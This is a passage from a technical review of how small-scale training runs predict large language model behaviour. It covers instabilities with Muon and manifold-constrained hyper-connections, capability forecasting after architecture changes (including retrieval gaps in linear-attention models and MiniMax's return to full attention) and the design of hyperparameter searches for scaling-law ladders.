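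Moonshot's proposed explanation is that, because Muon's updates are equally strong in all directions, they may be more likely than Adam's to line up with directions that are already strong in the weights and strengthen them further. The attention score multiplies the query and key weights together, which compounds any growth. In an earlier Moonshot model, Muon spread the weights' strength over more directions than Adam, as the explanation requires, but this doesn't test whether Muon's updates line up with the strong directions and strengthen them.

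*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) later found the same problem in a smaller model that already used normalization. The model was based on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and trained with Muon. OLMo 3 normalizes the queries and keys of all heads in a layer together, which limits their combined size but lets a few heads grow at the expense of the others. Attention scores kept rising, and the gradients eventually spiked. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth. The report attributes the problem to the combination of Muon and layer-wide normalization, so a safeguard that works with one optimizer may need changing for another.

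### Wider residual connections at 27 billion parameters

*Hyper-connections* change the residual path itself. They carry several parallel streams of information between layers instead of one, and a learned matrix H mixes the streams at each step:

X_new = H × X_old + the layer's output.

After many layers, the original signal has been multiplied by all the mixing matrices. If training doesn't constrain these matrices, their product can drift far from its original scale.

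*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) tested hyper-connections with four streams. The main model had 27 billion total and 4.1 billion active parameters. Its loss surged after about 12,000 of 50,000 updates, and its gradients became unstable. The researchers measured the combined gain of the mixing matrices as the largest absolute row sum of their product for the forward signal, and the largest column sum for the gradients. The gain should ideally be 1, but it peaked at about 3,000. The model's 30 layers contain 60 mixing steps, so an average growth of only 14% per step would produce a gain that large.

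*Manifold-constrained hyper-connections* (mHC) address this problem by making every entry of a mixing matrix non-negative and every row and column add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the product of any number of such matrices meets the same constraints. The software enforces these constraints only approximately, but the combined gain never exceeded about 1.6. The loss surge disappeared, and the model's final loss was 0.021 below that of an ordinary transformer.

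The unconstrained model scored 48.9 on BBH, above the ordinary transformer's 43.8 but below mHC's 51.0. Xie and colleagues also trained models with 3 and 9 billion parameters, but at those sizes they compared only mHC with the ordinary design, so their results don't show at what size the instability begins. If the gain grows by 14% per step, it would reach about 25 in the 12-layer model with 3 billion parameters, which should be a clear warning to anyone who measured it.

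Choosing by loss alone could lead a developer to the riskier design. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of hyper-connections in a model with 15 billion total and 1 billion active parameters. Removing mHC's constraint gave a slightly lower loss (1.657 instead of 1.659) and a higher average on five benchmarks (56.2 instead of 55.0). A related version with unconstrained mixing also trained without trouble, but it multiplied some signals passed between layers by much larger factors than a version without mixing did.

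mHC's constraint may not always keep training stable. Zhang and colleagues trained 64-layer models with 230 billion total parameters at ten times the normal learning rate. The mHC model's gradients spiked to about 1.9 million, while two versions without mixing remained stable. Because the test combined great depth, many experts and a high learning rate, it doesn't show which of these caused the spikes. It also doesn't show that mHC would fail at a normal learning rate.

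mHC also leaves another route for amplification. It can multiply a layer's output by up to 2 before adding it to a stream. In *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model, the developers describe how this repeated amplification gradually produced extreme values at their model's size and depth. They kept the original limit early in training, then lowered it from 2 to 1.

### Warning signs in small runs

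The loss can look healthy while a failure develops. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model that makes predictions from tables, reports that learned multipliers on the attention scores kept growing even after the developers added query-key normalization. The loss hardly changed and the gradients grew only later, so logging the multipliers gave an earlier sign of the problem. The developers removed the learned multipliers from the normalization in the released model.

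A fixed limit on attention scores can also raise false alarms. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a score of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released model that works normally. In that model, 26 to 28 heads exceed Kimi K2's limit of 100. The largest score stayed within 1% of its original value during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a much gentler test than training from scratch, but the result suggests that growth in the score is a better warning sign than its size.

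*Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the fast attention software used in large runs doesn't readily expose the largest attention score. Developers have to modify the software or recompute the scores, which takes much less computation in a small run.

A small run may also be too short to fail. In the experiments for *MSign* (2026), an optimizer designed to prevent collapse, ordinary training collapsed in all four models, but at very different times:

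| Model size | Updates before collapse |
|---|---|
| 5 million parameters | about 30,000 |
| 40 million | about 50,000 |
| 1 billion | about 2,000 |
| 3 billion (mixture of experts) | about 3,000 |

The models differ in design as well as size, so the table doesn't establish a trend. But a developer who stopped the smallest run after 10,000 updates would have classed it as stable.

Measurements at several model sizes can show whether the risk of a training failure grows with scale. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tracks six indicators of this risk in mixture-of-experts models with 8 to 20 layers, all using the same transferred learning rate. A measure of attention-score size levelled off at about 200 to 220 at every depth, and extreme values in the layers' outputs became rarer as depth increased. This is good evidence for that recipe up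 to 20 layers, but some large models are much deeper, such as Kimi K2 with 61 layers.

### Failures that first appeared at size

Even a modest increase in size can expose a failure. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) describes 13 design changes that researchers tried at 3 billion parameters after testing them at 1.2 billion. Three diverged at the larger size, although they had trained at the smaller one. One of these, HybridNorm, moves some of the normalization to after the feed-forward layers. It gave a statistically significant improvement at 1.2 billion parameters but failed in all three repeat runs at 3 billion. The larger model had 28 layers instead of 24.

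The other two were a modified attention function and a reimplementation of hyper-connections. With the modified attention function, gradient size rose from 27 to 1,578 over about 1,600 updates before the computation failed. The hyper-connections model failed after 18,300 updates, and its gradients grew over roughly the last 3,300. Logging gradients during these runs would have given some warning, but checking only whether the smaller models trained successfully would not have.

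DeepSeek later used both Muon and mHC in models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion total parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that training still had repeated loss spikes, and that returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The spikes always coincided with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the routers seemed to make these values worse. DeepSeek therefore limited the values inside the experts and, when a spike occurred, temporarily chose experts using slightly older model parameters. Both measures helped, but the developers don't know exactly why. The mHC constraint had stabilized mixing at 27 billion parameters, but it could not prevent these spikes because they began elsewhere in the model.

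The *K2-Horizon* (2026) report on a family of open models (unrelated to Kimi K2) applies the same spike detector to every training run. It classes the models with 0.9, 3.7, 32 and 36 billion parameters as stable, with at most 1.2 returns to an earlier checkpoint per 100,000 updates. Most of its analysis covers the 375-billion-parameter model, whose developers handled spikes with restarts and returns to earlier checkpoints. Stable runs at about a tenth of that model's size therefore did not guarantee that its own training would be stable.

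The number format can also matter. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) separates the immediate trigger of a spike, such as rounding error, from the instability that makes a model vulnerable to it. A proxy that uses more precise arithmetic than the target could have the same instability but never spike. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause of loss spikes in large runs as an open problem with several competing explanations. Until researchers settle it, developers can log the quantities behind known failures in a small run, but they can't be sure those include the one that will matter in the target.

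## Predicting capabilities after an architecture change

A target run can reach its predicted loss and still produce a model that is worse than expected at writing code or answering questions about a document, because loss measures such abilities only indirectly. To forecast a benchmark score, developers usually predict a smooth quantity such as loss, then convert it into a score using results from existing models. After an architecture change, they must also assume that the new design has the same capabilities as the old one at the same loss. The evidence supports this assumption for short questions about knowledge and common sense, but not for finding facts in a text.

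### Why the forecast takes two steps

Benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate because they can stay flat while a model improves. Suppose a question has four possible answers. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and one of the wrong answers 4%, and a larger model gives them 8% and 9%. The right answer is now four times as likely, but accuracy is the same because both models choose the wrong one. A model that gave them 12% and 10% would get the question right.

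In the first step, the developer therefore fits a scaling law to something smoother, such as the loss or the logarithm of the right answer's probability. In the second, the developer fits a curve that turns this quantity into a score. The curve is often S-shaped, because scores begin at chance level and level off near 100%. For a test with four answers per question, it could be

accuracy = 25% + 75%/(1 + e^(−s(x − m))),

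where x is the smooth quantity, m is the midpoint of the curve and s is its steepness. With s = 10, an error of 0.02 in x changes the predicted accuracy by almost 4 percentage points near the midpoint, but by only about 0.3 points when x is 0.4 below it. The same error in the first step can be harmless or serious, depending on where the target lands.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, argues that errors compound across the two steps. The researchers fitted a power law directly to the logarithm of accuracy, with the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and it extrapolated better than the two-step method on models with up to 17 billion parameters. A direct law needs no conversion from other models, but it describes the scores of only one recipe, so a developer who changes the architecture has to train a new ladder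 with models large enough to score above chance.

### GPT-4's coding forecast

The GPT-4 report contains an early public forecast of a capability. OpenAI predicted results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and fitted

−(average log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

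where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left side is 2 for a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and k is 0.1. The geometric average of the pass rates is then 13.5%. A thousandfold increase in compute halves the left side to 1, which raises the average to about 37%.

OpenAI fitted the law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the predictions before training ended, using only information available before training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published plot shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The formula has no term for mistakes that persist at any scale. Such mistakes would matter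 most where the pass rate is close to 100%, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they caused the miss.

The method can't handle problems that small models never solve, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. One of OpenAI's stated reasons for predicting capabilities was to improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment, but the method can't forecast a dangerous ability that small models never show.

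OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so extending the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse, but it did much better than the smaller models.

### Delphi's forecasts

Marin used the two-step method to forecast its Delphi models' scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), HumanEval, and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). It had predicted the models' final loss to within 0.2%. The smooth quantity was the log-probability of the answer choices for MMLU, and the loss per byte of text for HumanEval and GSM8K, where the model writes out its answer. Marin then converted these quantities into scores using a sigmoid fitted to a pool of outside models.

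Marin needed outside models because Delphi's scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, and the ladder ends at 3 × 10²⁰. From the ladder, Marin could see that the right answers were becoming more likely, but not how that would affect the scores. The model cards describe this procedure without comparing the predicted and actual scores, so they are more useful for learning how to make such a forecast than for judging its accuracy.

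Marin evaluates the Delphi models alongside Qwen 3, Llama and OLMo 2. These are all similar transformers, so a conversion taken from the other models could plausibly work for Delphi. But a developer with an unusual architecture would have to take the conversion from models that process text differently.

### Does equal loss mean equal capability?

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this assumption the *perplexity-capability correspondence* in *Small-Scale Experiments*. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.) Most of their evidence for it comes from earlier work, but they also tested it on transformers with normalization either before or after each sublayer. On several easy tasks, accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both designs. They say the correspondence does not hold when the training data change.

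The main evidence comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model without attention. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints from their own and published models, they related each model's loss on general text to its loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions. The relationship followed

test loss = K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂,

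where E₁ and E₂ are the irreducible losses on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. When they changed the training text, the curve moved a long way. When they replaced Llama with Mamba, it barely moved.

They also compared pairs of models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training:

| Training text | Loss on that kind of text, both models | Average test loss, Mamba | Average test loss, Llama |
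|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

In this experiment, the choice of training text affected test loss far more than the architecture did. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have nearly the same average loss across five collections of general text (3.63 and 3.61), but their test losses differ by 0.87. The largest gap between Mamba and Llama is 0.16. That is still large for an architecture comparison, and on the ARC-Easy benchmark alone, the Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu differ by 0.46. Models with equal loss therefore had similar but not identical test results when they were trained on the same text.

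The tests were also limited to short multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, such as HellaSwag and MMLU, and the researchers measured loss on the right answers instead of accuracy. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite one likely exception, a method that gradually adds layers during training and changes how perplexity translates into accuracy. Chen and colleagues' second variant also adds layers partway through training.

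Even if the correspondence held perfectly, a developer might be unable to predict the scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). On only 18 (39%), scores improved smoothly enough with loss to fit a simple law. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The 2024 paper proposed a law only for the average over many tasks and left individual tasks to later work.

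Small details of an experiment can also change the trend. Ten tasks appeared in both this dataset and another, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed noticeably. As loss decreased, scores on CommonsenseQA both rose and fell in one dataset but improved steadily in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. On BoolQ, the second dataset showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

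These results are compatible with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' findings. Two models with the same loss can have the same score on a task even if the score changes too irregularly with loss to predict at a lower loss. If models with the same loss do have the same score, a developer can choose between two architectures by comparing their losses, but forecasting the target model's score also requires the score to change regularly with loss.

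### A gain that small benchmark tests missed

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) examines how well standard benchmarks detect differences between architectures. It covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of the same high-quality text.

Sixteen of the runs compared Llama transformers with and without *Canon layers*, which let each token take information directly from its neighbours. If h_t is the vector for token t, a Canon layer computes

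h_t(new) = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_(t−1) + w₂h_(t−2) + w₃h_(t−3),

with trained weights w for every coordinate. In an ordinary transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, even from one word to the next. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, and the model should predict B. A Canon layer can copy information about the first A into B's position. Attention can then search for a position that follows an A and find B there. Canon layers add at most 0.15% to the number of parameters.

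In an earlier part of the series, Allen-Zhu had tested Canon layers at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for academic research. Differences between carefully tuned architectures mostly disappeared, and Canon's benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. In the longer runs, the benefit was clear in every setting:

| Parameters and tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks, without and with Canon | MMLU, without and with Canon | Tokens saved |
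|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7, 58.9 | 44.5, 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7, 58.7 | 45.5, 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3, 63.8 | 53.2, 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9, 67.7 | 60.6, 62.4 | 28% |

The last column shows how many fewer tokens the Canon model needed to reach the ordinary model's final MMLU score. At 8 billion parameters, the saving is equivalent to having about 1.4 times the compute. Allen-Zhu trained each model at two learning rates, and in every setting the worse Canon run had a higher benchmark average than the better ordinary run.

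The Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the gain is the combined effect of the two changes. The longer runs used better text than the earlier ones, and Allen-Zhu can't say whether the extra tokens or the better text made the gain visible. Noise clearly made the gain harder to see, since MMLU scores moved by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints even in the long runs, as much as Canon's final gain.

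Canon's results are consistent with the link between loss and capability. Perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell in every setting, and the benchmark averages rose. At 8 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 9.60 to 9.19. The small experiment failed because its benchmark scores were too noisy.

### Good average scores and poor retrieval

The other 48 runs used three designs that replace attention: gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2. A transformer keeps a key vector k and a value vector v for every earlier token. *Linear attention* adds them all into one matrix of fixed size:

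S_new = S_old + vkᵀ.

To retrieve something, the layer multiplies this matrix by a query vector q. The result is

Sq = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + … + (kₙ·q)vₙ.

If only one key matches the query, the layer retrieves that key's value. Other tokens whose keys partly match add interference. Practical versions reduce this interference by letting old entries fade, and Gated DeltaNet also corrects existing entries before adding new ones. These designs are attractive because each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

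By the usual measures, the linear models were as good as the transformers. At 8 billion parameters, they averaged between 67.3 and 68.0 on the 13 benchmarks, compared with 66.9 for the ordinary transformer. With Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet averaged 68.2 and the transformer 67.7.

Allen-Zhu then gave the models a simple retrieval test. The text states the birth years of five people, with unrelated passages from Wikipedia in between, and ends by asking for one of the years. Guessing among the five would be right 20% of the time. These are the results at 8 billion parameters:

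| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | at most 50.2% |

With 500 unrelated tokens, the larger linear models made only occasional mistakes, though accuracy fell as low as 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters. With 2,000, every linear model was unreliable. The linear models at the two smaller sizes had trained on longer stretches of text than the transformers, which should have given them an advantage.

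With Canon layers and 8 billion parameters, the transformer and Gated DeltaNet reached nearly the same loss after training on the same text. Their WikiText perplexities were 9.19 and 9.20, a difference in loss of about 0.001. Yet with 2,000 unrelated tokens in the context, the transformer answered more than 97% of the questions correctly, and Gated DeltaNet at most 68.2%. Allen-Zhu reports each measure at its best learning rate, so the perplexity and retrieval results may come from different runs, but this could hardly explain a gap of almost 30 points.

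Average loss can miss a weakness in using facts stated much earlier in a text, because most tokens can be predicted without them. Suppose 1% of tokens depend on such facts, and the weakness raises a model's loss on those tokens by 1. Its average loss rises by only 0.01, which slightly better predictions elsewhere can offset.

A retrieval benchmark can miss it too. In *needle-in-a-haystack* tests, a model must find one artificial sentence, such as one stating a "magic number", in a long text. With about 500 tokens of text, every model scored at least 99.4%. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the sentence is odd enough to give the model a strong signal to remember it, unlike an ordinary birth year.

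The linear models had enough memory to store five names and years, so limited capacity doesn't explain the failures. Allen-Zhu concludes that these designs learn retrieval more slowly, and doesn't rule out that much longer training or better data would fix the problem.

Canon layers had the opposite effect in small transformers. With 4,000 unrelated tokens, they raised the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer's retrieval accuracy from 39.8% to 93.1%, while its benchmark average rose by only 1.2 points. A change in how tokens exchange information can therefore improve or harm retrieval much more than one would predict from loss or average scores.

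### Synthetic tasks as proxies

Allen-Zhu had seen many of these differences earlier in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Those models trained on artificial data designed to teach one skill at a time, rather than on web text. In one task, the model has to follow a chain of links from one name to another. A transformer with Canon layers quickly reached near-perfect accuracy, but Mamba2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, also with Canon layers, struggled to reach 99% even on chains of only one or two links. Each of these small runs costs between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as one of the large runs.

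| Result on synthetic tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Confirmed |
| With Canon, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet | Differences within noise | Confirmed on standard benchmarks |
| Linear models are worse at retrieval | Visible, but less convincing | Confirmed |
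| Linear models learn to follow several links more slowly | All models fail | Nearly all models close to chance |

The last prediction is still untested on web text. In the simplest version of the task, the text states the birth years of Anna, Ben and Carla, for example, and then mentions three new people only by comparison, such as "David was born the same year as Ben". The model has to give the birth year of one of the new people. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 unrelated tokens removed most of that advantage. If no model has learned a skill, scores on that skill can't show which architecture would learn it best.

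Synthetic tasks avoid this problem because every model gets many examples of the skill. They therefore show how readily an architecture learns a skill when examples are plentiful, but not how much of it the architecture will learn from ordinary text. They can rank designs on a skill but can't forecast a benchmark score. Three confirmed predictions are encouraging, but the same researcher designed the tasks, used them to develop Canon layers and led the later tests. The evidence would be stronger if other groups used the tasks to predict results for designs they hadn't helped to develop.

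### Why MiniMax M2 returned to full attention

The AI company MiniMax had a similar experience with larger models. Its MiniMax-Text-01 combined a form of linear attention with full attention, the ordinary kind. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes comparisons of small models that supported this choice. Among several hybrids with 1 billion parameters, the one using MiniMax's own linear attention performed best. But the company returned to full attention for its later model M2.

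Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax published in October 2025. When the company developed MiniMax-Text-01, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks common at the time, including MMLU and BBH, and so did small hybrid models. At a larger scale, the hybrid had clear weaknesses in complex, multi-step reasoning.

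MiniMax then developed measurements for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun did not know whether those measurements would still track real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. Experiments on harder tasks also need far more compute to give a statistically clear result.

Allen-Zhu's results suggest why the weakness didn't show up in the small hybrids. If models with 8 billion parameters can barely follow two links, a smaller hybrid and a smaller transformer will both fail at such tasks and appear equal. The difference can show only once one of the designs is large enough to learn the skill. This explanation fits Sun's account, but Sun gives no scores or model sizes that could confirm it. MiniMax also had practical reasons for its choice. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision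 arithmetic, and the software for running it was less mature.

MiniMax separately tried *sliding-window attention*, in which some layers let each token attend only to nearby earlier tokens. It converted a model already trained with full attention, and performance fell noticeably on longer texts. According to Sun, the attention patterns that find distant information form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. Raschka writes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that MiniMax's technical report also describes tests of a sliding-window hybrid, after which the company kept full attention.

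*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a more successful model from another developer, a hybrid of sliding-window and full attention that matched or beat models with full attention in every layer. Its developers credit a small trained term that lets a token attend to little or nothing when nothing is relevant. Sun says that MiniMax's problem had nothing to do with this mechanism. The two results may still be compatible, since a failed conversion doesn't show how a model would perform if it were trained with sliding windows from the start. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that MiniMax still plans to use attention that needs less compute in its next model.

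### How far the evidence conflicts

Mayilvahanan and colleagues and Allen-Zhu both found that models with and without attention do about equally well on short questions about knowledge and common sense. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise developers to choose an architecture freely for efficiency, on the grounds that it has little effect on how loss translates into test results. *Small-Scale Experiments* goes further and treats capabilities as depending on loss alone when the data stay the same. The retrieval results contradict both conclusions, because models with the same training data and almost the same loss differed greatly in this basic skill.

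The risk of misprediction seems to depend on which part of the model the developer changes. Moving the normalization did not change the relationship between loss and accuracy on the tasks that Lourie and colleagues checked. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model with similar losses also had similar benchmark results. The largest discrepancies appeared when attention was replaced, which, unlike the other two changes, affects how the model retrieves information from earlier tokens. This evidence comes from only a few designs, and nobody seems to have tested retrieval as thoroughly for the less drastic changes.

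It is an open question whether capabilities can be predicted after a change of optimizer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the learning rate, schedule and weight decay, but did not try Muon. Their comparison of Adam with AdamW failed because most of the Adam runs did not converge. Khona and colleagues' largest Muon model scored higher than its AdamW counterpart on coding and lower on mathematics, but they did not compare the two models at equal loss.

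A developer who replaces attention can therefore use a new loss curve to forecast scores on knowledge benchmarks, if the training data match those of the models used to fit the conversion from loss to score. The developer needs to measure retrieval separately on the new design, using ordinary facts and texts of realistic length. For skills that small models don't learn from web text, such as following two links, synthetic tasks can show which design learns faster, but no existing method predicts how well the large target model will do.

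## Designing small runs that test a new architecture

A developer who changes the architecture can train a new ladder of small runs and compare it with the old design's. However, poorly tuned settings can hide a real difference or create a false one, and forecast errors can be larger than the difference between the designs. Reducing tuning errors takes fairly little compute, because the models that need the most tuning are the smallest. To limit forecast errors, it is usually safer to compare the designs at each compute budget than to extrapolate each curve separately. Developers can also use results from runs of other designs, but this is least reliable for unfamiliar architectures.

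### How many combinations of settings to try

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning a scaling law needs. They trained transformers with 4 to 268 million parameters and drew seven settings at random for each run, including the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and warmup. They fitted the two-variable law to the best runs at 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on the larger models. With 4 combinations of settings per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

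Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a usable law for the loss, although Pearce and Song found that the count can strongly affect the estimate of the best model size. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error on the largest model by 98%, but a rough law was visible without it.

Small models need so much tuning because few combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of including such a combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one. Even this target is loose, because if a token averages 4.5 characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token, several times the difference between most competing designs.

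The number of runs needed to get closer depends on how many settings really matter. Near the best combination, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. If γ independent directions matter, the combinations within a gap ε of the best loss fill a region whose radius is proportional to √ε, so their share of the search space is proportional to ε^(γ/2). The best of M random runs typically lands where this share is about 1/M, which gives

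gap ∝ M^(−2/γ).

Ten times as many runs shrink the gap 100-fold if γ = 1, tenfold if γ = 2, and less than fivefold if γ = 3. Lourie and colleagues calculate that 14 runs at γ = 1 are as accurate as 100 runs at γ = 2 or 858 at γ = 3. Their estimates of γ fell to about 1 as models grew, even though the search varied seven settings. The formula leaves out random variation between runs, which limits how precisely any search can find the best loss.

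A search of 256 combinations isn't always necessary. Lourie and colleagues searched learning rates across four orders of magnitude, but a developer with a good first guess can search a much narrower range. Wang and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size, trying at most 20 combinations for each model and budget, and their fitted laws missed the measured losses by about 0.25% on average. But first guesses come from experience with similar designs, so they are least reliable for an unusual architecture. Lourie and colleagues also used AdamW without μP, and note that μP might change how sensitivity depends on size.

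Searching over small models takes relatively little compute because training compute grows with the square of model size when the number of tokens grows in proportion to the parameters. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Training 256 models at each of the four smallest sizes takes about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

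### Which sizes affect the forecast most

An error in the measured loss changes the forecast more at some sizes than at others. Lourie and colleagues give a formula for this effect when a straight line is fitted to the logarithm of the loss at equally spaced sizes. The table applies their formula to four sizes and shows how the forecast changes if one measured loss is 1% too high.

| Size with the error | Forecast one step beyond the ladder | Forecast four steps beyond |
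|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.5% lower | 1.4% lower |
| Second | no change | 0.3% lower |
| Third | 0.5% higher | 0.8% higher |
| Largest | 1.0% higher | 1.9% higher |

Incomplete tuning always makes the measured loss too high. At the smallest size, this makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too optimistic, while at the largest size in the fit it makes the forecast too pessimistic. If a new design is harder to tune than the old one only at small sizes, its forecast will look too good.

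Combining these effects with the tuning formula gives a plan for dividing a fixed amount of compute. The smallest models should get the most runs and the largest models the most compute. If a run at each size uses four times as much compute as one at the size below, the largest size should get about 0.8 times as many runs as the next one down, and 3.2 times as much compute. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tested the plan experimentally. The plan also leaves out the irreducible loss. Estimating this constant requires accurate losses at intermediate model sizes too, because they show how strongly the curve bends.

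### Testing pre-norm against post-norm

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on a question that researchers had already settled, which was where to put the normalization step in each transformer layer. This step rescales signals to a standard size. The original 2017 transformer normalized the signal after adding each sublayer's output to it (post-norm). Most later models normalize the sublayer's input instead (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. A 2019 study favoured it in most cases but found post-norm better for translation with plentiful data, and a theoretical analysis in 2020 showed that pre-norm improves the gradients at the start of training.

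The new test used three model sizes, with the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the other settings drawn at random. Post-norm was harder to tune, so it got about four times as many runs at the two smaller sizes.

| Parameters | Pre-norm runs | Post-norm runs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 128 | 511 | Fitting |
| 34 million | 128 | 512 | Fitting |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 | Checking the forecast |

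By the conversion above, all these runs together cost less than five runs with a billion parameters each.

Before comparing the designs, the researchers checked whether the search had come close to the best settings. If it had, the losses of the best runs should follow the distribution that a noisy quadratic surface would produce. Pre-norm's losses readily followed it, but post-norm's did so only among a smaller group of its best runs. They also checked whether larger models were easier to tune. With pre-norm, more runs clustered near the best loss as models grew. With post-norm, the improvement was slight, and many runs still clustered around a worse loss. Loss was a reasonable basis for choosing between the designs because both had similar accuracy on easy tasks at equal loss. The laws fitted at the two smaller sizes predicted the losses at 134 million parameters very well for pre-norm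 and fairly well for post-norm.

Pre-norm scaled better over the tested range, but the prediction for much larger models depended on whether the fits assumed the same irreducible loss for both designs. With a separate value for each design, the fitted post-norm curve eventually dropped below the pre-norm curve, whereas with a shared value the pre-norm curve stayed lower.

An invented example shows how the same small runs can support both verdicts. Let x be compute relative to the smallest run, and suppose the largest of the small runs is at x = 100. Pre-norm's loss is 1.80 + 1.20x^(−0.10). Post-norm's results fit either 1.70 + 1.35x^(−0.09), which has its own irreducible loss, or 1.80 + 1.25x^(−0.0991), which has the same irreducible loss as pre-norm.

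| Relative compute x | Pre-norm | Post-norm, own irreducible loss | Post-norm, shared irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.050 | 3.050 |
| 10 | 2.753 | 2.797 | 2.795 |
| 100 | 2.557 | 2.592 | 2.592 |
| 10,000 | 2.278 | 2.289 | 2.302 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.101 | 2.089 | 2.118 |

The two post-norm curves differ by less than 0.1% within the ladder, but at a million times the smallest budget, post-norm is ahead on one and behind on the other. As compute grows, the reducible loss shrinks towards zero, so comparing two extrapolated curves comes down to comparing their estimated irreducible losses, which small runs determine poorly. When Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data, but their irreducible losses varied widely.

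A shared irreducible loss is easier to defend in theory but can distort the fitted exponents, so Lourie and colleagues didn't rely on extrapolation alone. They preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune at every size, scaled better across the sizes they tested, and still came out ahead when the fits shared an irreducible loss.

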